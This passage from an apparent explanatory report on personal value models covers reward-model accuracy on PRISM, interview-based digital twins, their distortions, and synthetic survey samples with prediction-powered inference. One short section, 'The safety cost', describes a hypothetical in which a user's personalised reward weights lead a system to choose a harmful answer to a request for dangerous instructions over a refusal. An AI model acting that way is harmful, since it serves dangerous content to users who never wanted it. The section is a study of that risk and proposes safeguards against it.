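
| Accuracy on PRISM | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Rezk and colleagues, full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 62.5% | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% | 60.3% (better of two versions) |
| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% | 60.3% |
| PReF | not tested | not tested | 62.7% |
| Meta-learning | not tested | 64.9% | not tested |

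LoRe's 71.0%, from the paper that proposed it, is the outlier. Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce this result, because of a known fault in how it prepares the data. Without that figure, no personal method in the two later comparisons beats the shared reward by more than half a point. Cai and colleagues' meta-learning reached 65.3% with newer embeddings (the numbers that represent each text), but they didn't test the shared reward with those embeddings.

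PReF's reported success on PRISM is also hard to compare with Rezk and colleagues' results. PReF needs many people to judge the same pair of replies, but each person in PRISM had separate conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate the raters and produce 50 judgements for each pair. Rezk and colleagues used the real judgements but had to modify PReF to score single replies, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

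PRISM has only about 20 comparisons per person, and a weight estimated from so few can easily be less accurate than the population average. Personal methods do better with more data per person or simpler preferences. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, which Rezk and colleagues describe as testing simple preferences about style, PAL scored 87.0% and LoRe 82.6%, compared with 73.7% for the shared reward. VPL and PReF scored lower than the shared reward. But in Cai and colleagues' version of the Reddit test, with 50 to 150 judgements per person, the best personal method beat the shared reward by only one to two points.

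Averages can hide people whom a model serves badly. In Cai and colleagues' test on PRISM, their method was right only 38% of the time for the worst-served tenth of users, which is below chance. They see such results as a sign that models struggle with unusual people, but luck could account for most of the low score. If everyone has ten test comparisons and the model is right 65% of the time for each person, the tenth with the lowest scores will still average about 37%. Researchers would need more judgements from particular people to show that a model fails them.

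### Accurate rewards and useful replies

Rezk and colleagues also tested whether more accurate rewards lead to better-steered models. They checked whether the scoring rule in guided decoding, which combines the language model's probabilities with the reward, ranked the reply a person had chosen above the one she had rejected. They then ranked the methods by this test and by reward accuracy, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Tau was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the dataset and the size of the language model. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 54% to 66% of pairs of methods, while unrelated rankings would agree on about half.

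Ranking two existing replies doesn't directly test whether a model can write a good one, so the researchers also had models write titles for academic abstracts. They measured how many words each title shared with the one the author had written. As an alternative to a reward, they included in the prompt the author's earlier examples that were most relevant to the new abstract.

| Word overlap with the author's title, by size of language model | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
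|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Shared reward | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Best personal reward | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| Retrieved examples | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

Personal rewards gave no visible benefit over the shared reward at any model size. LoRe's reward was about 19 points less accurate than the shared reward at ranking titles, but the titles produced with it were just as close to the authors' own. Retrieved examples worked worse than rewards for the two smaller models and clearly better for the two larger ones, presumably because larger models learn patterns better from a few examples.

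Rezk and colleagues blame the earlier, more favourable results on code that doesn't reproduce them, missing comparisons with a shared reward, and datasets too different to compare. They also criticise using the same reward to steer a model and to grade it. The shared reward scored titles it had steered above unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, although the steered titles were barely better by word overlap. Guided decoding had found text that scored highly but was no closer to what the author would write.

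Their own tests used models that are small by current standards, with at most half a billion parameters for the reward models and seven billion for the language models. They tested only guided decoding, so the results might not hold for fine-tuning or best-of-N sampling. Titles are also an odd measure of a person's preferences, because an author's earlier titles contain the vocabulary of her field, and retrieving them as examples could raise the overlap without capturing her taste. Even so, a team that can fit a person's judgements into a prompt should try that before training a personal reward, and should report results for both alongside a shared reward fitted to the same data.

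### What reward models miss about individuals

*Personalized RewardBench* tries to separate personal preference from general quality. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about the arts, lifestyle or society. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that met the user's criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Human raters scored both kinds of reply highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness (4.3 to 5.0 out of 5), but on the user's own criteria, the replies written to meet them averaged nearly 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

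The best result by any reward model was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on the lifestyle questions without any information about the user. This score therefore measures how far individual wishes overlap with what people generally want, such as a clear structure or practical advice. When the same model received the user's actual criteria, its accuracy was 98% to 99%. A personal model has to close this gap of 20 points or so. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the replies, which may have helped it tell them apart.

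Fine-tuned personal reward models did worse than Gemini, scoring 49% to 71% without the user's history, depending on the method, the subject and the underlying language model. The benchmark is hard for them because each user has only one question, with no earlier comparisons to fit weights from. The researchers had to rebuild VPL and PAL to read descriptions of the user instead. A more promising approach was to train a separate model to infer the user's criteria for each question from her history, then pass those criteria to the reward model, which often worked better than leaving the history out.

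In its creators' tests, the benchmark's scores predicted the quality of steered replies better than two earlier benchmarks did, but the link was still weak. Across six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for fine-tuning. The least accurate model was the second best at steering in both cases. These correlations are very uncertain with only six models, but they are consistent with Rezk and colleagues' view that a team shouldn't choose a reward for steering by its ranking accuracy alone.

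### The safety cost

In a 2025 study by Yijiang River Dong and colleagues, personalisation reduced performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. The weighted sum shows one way this can happen. Suppose somebody asks for dangerous instructions. A plain refusal scores 0.9 and 0.1 on the two features from earlier, and a friendly, harmful answer scores 0.2 and 0.8. Tom's weights give the refusal the higher reward (1.9 against 1.2), while Marta's weights favour the harmful answer (1.8 against 1.1). She has never judged such a request and might be horrified by the harmful answer, but the system would choose it for her because her weights were fitted to her taste in comments on letters.

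A developer can keep a separate safety score that personal weights can't change, and run every personal model through the same safety and reasoning tests as the shared model. For a team that only wants to predict Marta's values, the harmful answer is just a wrong prediction. The team can find such mistakes by asking her to compare a few pairs of answers in which safety or accuracy conflicts with tone.

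## Testing the model against the person

A personal value model can look excellent or nearly useless at predicting answers it hasn't seen, depending on how the team scores the predictions and what they compare the score with.

### What to hide from the model

The model's material must not include the test answers or anything that reveals them. In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed people and then had models predict their answers to a survey. They checked all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions from the test as a result.

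A hidden answer can be easy to guess from answers to similar questions. For example, one survey question asks whether sex before marriage is wrong, and another asks the same about people aged 14 to 16. In a test on 100 people, models that had the rest of a person's survey answers were right 64% of the time. Accuracy fell to 60% when the researchers also hid the person's answers to other questions in the same block.

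To find out whether a model can predict Marta's views on something new, a team therefore has to hide whole topics, as in *ExpertIVS*, or ask her about things that didn't come up before. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) studies attitudes to retirement, and also compares its models with real participants on questions about other subjects. The hidden answers don't have to be multiple-choice. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses published interviews with real people and tests simulations against answers the simulations haven't seen.

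### Accuracy and correlation

There are two common scores for predictions on a numerical scale. Individual-level accuracy measures how close the predictions are to people's answers:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer) / (length of the scale)

Correlation across people measures whether the model gives higher predictions to the people who answer higher. Researchers calculate it separately for each question.

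Suppose people rate the importance of honesty from 1 to 5, and two models predict their answers:

| Actual answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| First model predicts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second model predicts | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

The first model makes the same prediction for everyone. It is off by 0.8 points on average on a scale 4 points long, so its accuracy is 0.80. The second model is off by 1 point on average, so its accuracy is only 0.75, but it puts everyone in the right order and has a correlation of 1. A team that learned the true average and spread could make the second model's predictions perfect by rescaling them. Rescaling wouldn't help the first model, because its predictions would still be the same for everyone.

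Correlation and accuracy also diverge in real data. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) predicted people's sense of lacking control, first from demographics alone and then from hundreds of their earlier answers. The correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

### The retest and the baselines

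People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / accuracy of the person's retest

A normalised accuracy of 1 means that the model predicts the person's answers as well as the person reproduces them two weeks later. A model can score above 1, although researchers often treat it as a ceiling. If Tom randomly answers yes to a question 80% of the time, his answers on two occasions agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.8 / 0.68, or 1.18.

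Memory has the opposite effect, making people look more consistent. Existing panel surveys can help check for this. The sociologists Hout and Hastings estimated the reliability of questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, from people who answered it three times at two-year intervals. Reliability averaged 0.73 across 131 questions, after allowing for real changes of mind. In the two-week retest by Park and colleagues, the correlation between people's answers to the same questions averaged 0.81. Memory may account for part of the difference.

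Random answers also score above zero on normalised accuracy, so a team should report what simple baselines achieve on the same questions. The most revealing baseline is usually to predict the most common answer to each question for everyone. Another is to give the same language model only the person's demographics, which shows how much the rest of the person's data adds.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

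Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults from an opt-in panel in 2024, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours. It followed a script that other researchers had written for the American Voices Project, a national interview study, and added about 80 follow-up questions. The script first asks for the person's life story, then covers subjects such as family, work, health, money, politics and race. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

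Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five games with real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To build an agent, the researchers put a person's whole transcript into GPT-4o's prompt. They added notes on the transcript that GPT-4o had written in the role of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each survey question, GPT-4o selected the most relevant expert's notes, reasoned about why the person might choose each option, and picked one. Other agents received the person's answers to the rest of the survey and the personality questionnaire, with or without the transcript.

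Agents given a person's interview picked that person's exact answer to 65.7% of 150 survey questions. People who retook the survey repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing the agents' accuracy by people's own consistency gives a normalised accuracy of 0.83. This ratio was 0.82 for agents given survey answers, 0.86 for agents given both interviews and survey answers, and 0.74 for agents given only demographics.

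In a revision from autumn 2026, Park and colleagues corrected the demographic figure to 0.71, because the original run hadn't used the description of people that the paper gave. They also rebuilt all the agents with Claude Opus 5.5, this time without the expert notes, which no longer made a difference:

| Information about the person | Normalised accuracy, GPT-4o | Normalised accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Exact answers, Opus 5.5 |
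|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.71 | 0.77 | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.88 | 69.3% |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.88 | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 0.92 | 72.8% |

A normalised accuracy of 0.92 is misleading because a model can score fairly high without any information about the individual. On 132 of the questions, giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 57.2% of the time, while participants' retest answers matched their original ones 78.8% of the time, so this baseline has a normalised accuracy of about 0.73. Agents given demographics closed 6% of the gap between the baseline and the retest, agents given interviews closed 51%, and agents given both closed 68%.

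This accuracy is still impressive because the agents had no access to anyone's answers to the question they were predicting. A conventional machine-learning model needed about 840 other participants' answers to each question to do equally well (72.6%). When the researchers trained a smaller open model on other participants' interviews and answers, it reached 75.2%.

The interviews may have been longer than necessary. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered the interview agents' accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it by 0.8. A team on a tight budget could probably hold much shorter interviews, although a 24-minute interview wouldn't cover the same material as random pieces of a two-hour interview.

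The interview agents were also weaker on values than the average suggests. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 to 1 for perfect agreement. On facts and behaviour, such as whether someone works for the government, the agents scored 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the retest. On social and moral attitudes they scored only 0.27, compared with 0.62 for the retest. Adding survey answers raised the agents' score on attitudes to 0.40. The interviews therefore revealed much less about people's moral views than about their circumstances.

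Newer language models have improved accuracy, but not by making better use of personal information. In a subset of 50 participants, with the same interviews and prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol was 5 points more accurate than GPT-4o and did as well as Opus 5.5. But in the full sample, switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 improved the demographic agents almost exactly as much as the agents with the richest data.

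### Twins built from questionnaires

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset for building digital twins of the 2,058 Americans whom Toubia and colleagues retested. Each person answered about 500 questions over four sessions totalling nearly two and a half hours. The questions cover demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biases in judgement, and what people would pay for products. Twins given all of a person's other answers predicted that person's held-out answers with 72% accuracy, or 0.88 when divided by people's own retest accuracy. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested.

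Most of these held-out questions came from well-known experiments, which may have been in the language model's training data. That data can't have included any participant's answers, but the model may have learned from it how people usually respond. Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, therefore ran 19 further studies, many of them new, on members of the same panel. They asked people how fair they found hidden fees, whether they would apply for a job where an algorithm screened applicants, and which news articles they would share. The team specified its 164 outcomes in advance and used GPT-4.1 for the twins.

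The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.817 for people's own retest on the panel's earlier questions. This puts the twins about 63% of the way from random answers to the retest, but twins given only demographic information did about as well. The correlation across people was higher with the full data than with demographics alone, but still averaged only 0.20.

A conventional model would have needed about 180 people's answers to each new question to match that correlation. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Peng and colleagues conclude that correlations much above 0.3 may be unrealistic with this kind of data. They also tried other language models, including GPT-5, but GPT-4.1 worked best overall. Summaries of each person's answers did about as well as the full records, at a tenth of the length.

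The correlations were highest for subjects such as personality and how people interact with technology. They were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than the others. Questions about values often fall into both groups.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Park and colleagues' normalised accuracy of 0.86 and Peng's correlation of 0.20 don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Park and colleagues also report correlations far above 0.20 for the personality questionnaire and the games, but they calculate their headline figures across questions for each person, while Peng's are calculated across people for each question. If nearly everyone gives away more money in one game than in another, a model that predicts only this difference will correlate well with each person across the games, even though it can't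 identify who is generous.

In their supplementary material, Park and colleagues calculate the correlation both ways for the Opus 5.5 agents:

| | Across questions, for each person | Across people, for each trait or game |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits: interview agents | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Personality traits: people's retest | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Money games: demographic agents | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Money games: interview agents | 0.48 | 0.11 |
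| Money games: people's retest | 0.90 | 0.44 |

In the games, the interview agents scored worse than the demographic agents on the first measure and better on the second. The second measure is the relevant one for a personal value model, and on it the interviews revealed little about who would be generous.

The agents did much better on the survey, so the choice of measure doesn't explain everything. With both sources, their correlation across people was 0.64 on questions with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes-or-no questions. These figures estimate correlations between the attitudes behind the answers, which tend to be higher than correlations between the answers themselves, but they are still far above 0.20. The age of the language model doesn't explain the difference either, since interview agents that used GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, reached 0.51 and 0.60.

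Whether the data comes from interviews or questionnaires also seems to matter little, since the two kinds of agent were equally accurate on the survey. A more likely explanation is how closely the data relates to the test. The survey covers politics, religion, work and family, as do the interviews and the remaining survey answers. The Columbia twins had to predict opinions on hiring algorithms from personality scores and puzzles. When Park's agents had to predict how people would behave in the games, which their data contained little information about, their correlation was about 0.11, lower than the Columbia average.

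### Five distortions

The journal version of the Columbia study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, calls digital twins "funhouse mirrors" and lists five ways they distort people. Park and colleagues tested their Opus 5.5 agents for the same five distortions.

Twins show insufficient individuation when their answers stay too close to the language model's default answers and differ too little from one another. In the Columbia study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. To measure how close agents stay to the model's defaults, Park's team also asked Opus 5.5 the survey questions without any information about a person. The demographic agents agreed with this generic respondent on 75% of questions and with the real person on only 61%. Agents given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic respondent on 64% and with the real person on 73%.

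A twin stereotypes when it resembles a typical member of the person's demographic group more than it resembles the person. Agents given only a short paragraph of self-description stereotyped strongly, matching the demographic agents' answers on 75% of questions and the person's on 60%. Agents given only an interview or only survey answers still leaned slightly towards the stereotype, while those given both leaned slightly towards the person.

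Ideological bias is a consistent slant in the answers. The Columbia twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more comfortable with hiring algorithms. Park's agents built from both sources leaned neither left nor right on average, but their answers also reflected a somewhat kinder view of human nature than the participants' did.

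Twins are hyper-rational when they show more knowledge and make fewer mistakes than the people they model. Richer data didn't reduce this. In a game where each player gains by keeping their own money but the group gains if everybody shares, people put 74% of their money into the common pool. Agents with the two sources combined and demographic agents both put in 56%, and Opus 5.5 without any information about a person put in 50%.

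The remaining distortion, representation bias, means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others.

### Which groups the models get wrong

The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Park's demographic agents showed similar gaps by education and income, and richer data narrowed them:

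| Gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups, in percentage points | Demographic agents | Interview and survey agents | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Political views | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The remaining gaps in accuracy between groups are no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups answer. The agents were least accurate for the groups whose answers changed most between sessions, such as people who hadn't finished high school. Part of the accuracy gaps may therefore be noise that no model could predict, though some of that noise may come from badly worded questions.

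Political moderates were among the best predicted in the Columbia study and the worst predicted in Park's. This is probably another effect of scoring. The Columbia score depends on how close a prediction is to the person's answer, and an answer near the middle of a scale is never far from any prediction. Park's survey score counts only exact matches, so moderates have no such advantage.

A score that requires a retest also leaves some people out, so it describes the more dependable respondents. About 28% of the participants whom the recruitment firm invited to the retest didn't complete it, and the main results exclude them. When Park and colleagues built agents for these people too, the agents with both sources were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for agents of people who completed the retest.

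### Whether the answers fit together as people's do

A model can predict individual answers well and still get the relations between them wrong. This matters to anyone who measures a value with a questionnaire, because the method assumes the answers are related in a certain way.

Among the participants in Park's study, a person's view on one issue revealed fairly little about their views on others. But correlations between pairs of survey questions were 1.7 times as strong for agents with both sources as for the participants themselves, and 2.8 times as strong for demographic agents. Political ideology had an average correlation of 0.26 with the participants' attitudes, 0.38 with those of agents with both sources, and 0.57 with those of demographic agents. If Marta is a conservative who supports gun control, a model is likely to miss that combination, though it may be one of the most distinctive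 things about her.

Answers to different questions correlate more strongly for the interview agents than for people, partly because the agents' answers are less noisy. The agents gave the same answer 96% of the time when the researchers ran them twice, compared with 80% for people asked twice, two weeks apart. Correcting for noise in both groups reduced the ratio of the agents' correlations to people's from 2.0 to about 1.4.

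A questionnaire will look better when models fill it in than when people do. The usual measure of how well the items in a scale agree was 0.91 for the richer agents' personality answers and 0.84 for people's. A team that tests a new values questionnaire on models could therefore conclude that its items measure one value when people's answers would show two.

The same caution applies to findings from experiments. In one of five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, people read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident. Those who read that the switch was deliberate were more likely to choose a task about blame and punishment. The agents with both sources showed the same effect, but twice as large. Across the five experiments, these agents' effects were typically 4.9 times as large as people's, although the order of the experiments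 from weakest to strongest effect was mostly correct. The agents also showed 12 differences between groups, such as men and women, but 11 of these didn't appear among the participants.

Simulated answers can therefore suggest which effects are worth testing on people, but they are a poor guide to the size of those effects or whom they affect most. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) argues that researchers should check systematically for such failures before using synthetic populations in social simulations.

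### A checklist for claims about a person's values

Anyone who reads that a model has captured people's values can ask:

- Which answers did the model have to predict, and had it seen the same person's answers on that topic?
- How well would the most common answer have done on the same questions? If the claim gives only a normalised accuracy, look for the raw figures.
- How well does the same language model do with demographics alone?
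- What is the correlation across people for each question, and what is it for their own retest?
- Does the score hold for moral and political questions, or does it come mostly from facts about people's lives?
- Does Marta's model predict Marta better than Tom's model does?
- Who dropped out before the test, and how do the results differ by education, income and political views?
- Has anyone compared the predictions with choices that cost people something?
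- Which version of the language model produced the result, and has anyone repeated the test with the version now in use?

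## Estimating a population's values from personal models

Suppose a team has interviewed 1,000 adults from a probability sample, then built and tested a model of each. It now wants to know what share of the country's adults would choose a frank comment on their writing over a gentle one, a question the interviews didn't include. It could put the question to the models and average their answers, using each person's survey weight. Or it could also ask some of the people themselves, and combine their answers with the models' to get a more precise estimate than those few people's answers would give alone.

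On either route, the team should average the models' probabilities rather than their best guesses. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing the frank comment, then "frank" is the best guess for each person and is right 60% of the time. Averaging these guesses would give an estimate that 100% of the population prefers frankness, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 60%.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that some prompt changes that improved a model's predictions of individuals made its population estimates worse. Using the model's best guess for each person doesn't fully explain this, because pooling each model's repeated answers gave results in the same direction. On a question about vaccine safety, the models avoided the neutral option, which people often choose when they have no opinion. In another experiment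 the paper cites, people chose "not sure" 16% of the time, while synthetic respondents chose it 4% of the time.

### Synthetic samples in place of people

A synthetic sample is a set of model-generated respondents used in place of human ones. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave a language model backstories based on the demographics of real survey participants and had it answer as each of them. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), they reported that these "silicon samples" reproduced how subgroups answered and how demographics, attitudes and behaviour were related. A year later, James Bisbee and colleagues got averages close to those of real people, but the synthetic answers varied less than real ones. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) adds that 48% of the regression coefficients in Bisbee's study differed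 significantly from those for real people.

Pew tested the method in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) by putting the questions from three of its recent American Trends Panel surveys to digital twins and comparing their answers with the panel's. Hou and Wang report that, across nearly 300 questions, the estimated share choosing an answer was off by about 12 percentage points on average. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a random sample of about 11 people would be as accurate. The panel's own errors averaged only 2.6 points in Mercer and Lau's comparison with government figures.

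The twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. They were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results also changed with the AI model.

Shrinking every group difference won't fix this, because other systems already make those differences too small. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS gave estimates for every party's supporters that were too close to an even split. It was off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, but by only 6.6 overall. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI substitutes are inaccurate.

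*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 language models with a large survey of Americans' policy opinions. The models relied heavily on a person's party and much less on anything else about them. They did considerably worse for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans, although people often want synthetic respondents because small groups are hard to reach. Reordering the facts about each person, without rewording them, could move the overall estimate by ten points or more, an uncertainty that a team won't see if it tries only one order.

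Simulated respondents can also give consistent answers when a survey is repeated without matching people's answers. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, both with people and with respondents generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. When a model generated all the respondents at once, 59% of the checks for consistency between waves succeeded. When it first invented a varied set of personas and then expanded them into a larger sample, 86% did, close to the 87% for people. But the average score for agreement with people's answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every condition.

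### How many people a model is worth

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as a number of human respondents. A model is worth k respondents if its estimates have the same average squared error as estimates from k people chosen at random. They described a population to sixteen models and asked each one what share of that population would choose each answer. Having a model play sixteen individual personas instead did not consistently improve the estimates.

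On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' estimates were as accurate as a sample of between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the range was higher, at 7 to 49, mainly because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where models do better. On questions from the General Social Survey, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 345 respondents, which suggests that it had memorised some of the published results. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, it was as accurate as a sample of 17 at most.

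These averages hide large differences between questions. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and a team could not tell from the model's answers whether a new question belonged to that tenth. Margins of error can mislead in the same way. Hou and Wang give an example in which a method's intervals contain the true figure 95% of the time on average, but only 59% of the time on the difficult tenth of questions and 99% on the rest.

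Models were particularly bad at estimating the views of groups within a population. Bang and colleagues took 246 questions from a weekly American poll that reported results for twenty groups, such as women, younger voters and supporters of each party. Assuming that every group answered exactly like the whole population was as accurate as polling 15 members of the group. Asking the models about each group directly was as accurate as polling between 6 and 27 members, depending on the model, so the weakest model did worse than the assumption. For men and women, whose views are close to the overall average, the assumption was as accurate as polling 179 people, and the best model was only as accurate as polling 34.

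### Why more synthetic respondents don't help

The average squared error of a synthetic sample has two parts:

average squared error = s²/M + bias²

Here M is the number of independent synthetic answers, s is their standard deviation, and the bias is the gap between the model's long-run average and the true figure for people. Generating more answers shrinks the first part but not the bias.

Suppose 45% of people prefer frank comments, but a model's simulated respondents prefer them 50% of the time. Hou and Wang calculate that with 100 simulated respondents, a standard 95% interval contains the true figure 81.4% of the time. With 1,000, it does so only 10.9% of the time, because the interval has narrowed around the wrong number. In Verasight's test, going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 lowered the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

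Weighting the synthetic sample may not help either, and can increase the error. In another example from Hou and Wang, a population is split equally between two groups. In the first group 30% would say yes, and in the second 70% would, so the true figure is 50%. A synthetic sample puts 70% of its respondents in the first group and overstates yes by 10 points in both groups. Its estimate is 52%, because the two errors nearly cancel. Weighting the groups equally corrects the mix but raises the estimate to 60%.

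Using several models doesn't remove the bias, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bang and colleagues found that the best combination of the sixteen models was as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best single model. If the models' errors had been unrelated, all sixteen together would have been as informative as 207 respondents. The two best models' estimates were much closer to each other than to the truth. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

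### Better personas and real answers

One attempted remedy is to describe respondents by their values or other deep dispositions as well as their demographics. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) does this to make synthetic respondents more varied and more reliable. But in one study it reviews, neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers to the World Values Survey. In another, a standard statistical model without a language model matched the best synthetic respondents. Using personas built on values also requires data on how common each combination of values is, which has to come from a survey of people.

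Giving a model some real results from the same population works better than adding more models. On the weekly polls, the strongest model alone was worth 31 respondents. When Bang and colleagues put the results of three other questions from the same survey in its prompt, it was worth 38.5, and with half the survey, 50.5. Adding the other twelve models in that test would have raised the original 31 only to 32.7.

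The effect was much larger for groups. With the whole population's result in the prompt, the strongest model's score rose from 27 to 163 respondents per group, and the weakest model's from 6 to 36. Most of the improvement comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of all adults and 62% of graduates prefer frankness, and a survey finds that the true figure for all adults is 40%. The team can keep the predicted gap of 12 points and estimate 52% for graduates. This removes the model's error if it overstates everyone's liking for frankness by the same amount.

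If two models' errors are equal in size and have correlation c, the two models together are worth 2/(1 + c) times as much as one. If one model's errors on two related quantities are equal in size and have correlation c, learning the true value of one quantity multiplies the model's worth on the other by 1/(2(1 − c)). At c = 0.8, adding a second model increases the worth by 11%, while learning the true value of the related quantity multiplies it by 2.5.

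Most of these polls were about politics, and the results for groups came from a single American pollster. The main findings did hold up on two later polls that the researchers had set aside. An earlier survey on the same question may be better than any of these methods. For questions repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was as accurate as a poll of 286 respondents. Basic values probably change more slowly than opinions about current politics, so a team should look for an existing survey before simulating anyone.

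### Prediction-powered inference

The second route keeps the human sample and uses the models to improve it. The simplest version treats a model worth k respondents as k extra people:

estimate = (n × share among those asked + k × model's predicted share) / (n + k)

Combining 20 human respondents with a model that is as informative as 23 respondents gives an estimate that is, on average, as accurate as a sample of 43. Bang and colleagues confirmed this on surveys they hadn't used to set the weights. But with 1,000 respondents, the same model increases the effective sample size by only 2%, and some of the model's bias remains in the estimate for any single question.

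Prediction-powered inference removes that bias. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it closely resembles older methods from survey sampling. A team needs a prediction for everyone in the population, or for a large random sample of it, and real answers from a smaller group:

estimate = mean human answer + w × (mean prediction for everyone − mean prediction for those asked)

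Suppose 52% of the people asked prefer the frank comment. The models predict an average of 57% for these people and 60% for everyone. The people asked seem, by chance, to like frankness a little less than the population does, so the team should raise its estimate. With w at 0.8, the estimate becomes 52 + 0.8 × (60 − 57), or 54.4%.

If the models overstate everyone's liking for frankness by another 10 points, both average predictions rise by 10 and the estimate stays the same. Even useless models wouldn't bias the estimate, because the two average predictions would differ only by chance. The same formula works for any average, including average utility if the team has measured utilities on a common scale.

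The method is valid only if the people asked are a random sample of the population or the team weights them correctly. In the earlier example, the half of the population that enjoys chatbots volunteered at a higher rate than the other half, so the study estimated that 60% of people prefer gentle comments, when the true figure is 55%. If the models' inputs identify the enthusiasts and the models predict both halves correctly, the average prediction is 60% for the volunteers and 55% for everyone. With w at 1, the estimate is then 60 + (55 − 60) = 55%. If the inputs carry no information about enthusiasm, the two averages are the same and the estimate stays at 60%.

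The team must also build the predictor without using the survey respondents' answers. In the extreme case where the models have memorised those answers, the average prediction for the respondents equals their average answer. With w at 1, the two cancel, and the estimate is just the average prediction for everyone, with all its bias. So Marta's answer to the question must stay out of her prompt, as in testing. If the team wants to train a predictor on the survey itself, it can divide the respondents into five groups and predict each group's answers with a model trained on the other four.

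### How much the models add

The gain depends on how well the predictions track differences between people. With predictions for the whole population, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (s² − 2wC + w²v)/n

where s² is the variance of people's answers, v is the variance of the predictions, C is the covariance between them and n is the number of people asked. The best choice of w is C/v, which gives

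variance = s²(1 − r²)/n

Here r is the correlation between predictions and answers across people, the same measure that averaged 0.20 for the Columbia twins. The table shows how many ordinary respondents 1,000 people are worth at different correlations:

| Correlation | With predictions for the whole population | With predictions for 5,000 people, including the 1,000 asked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 1,033 |
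| 0.4 | 1,190 | 1,147 |
| 0.6 | 1,563 | 1,404 |
| 0.8 | 2,778 | 2,049 |

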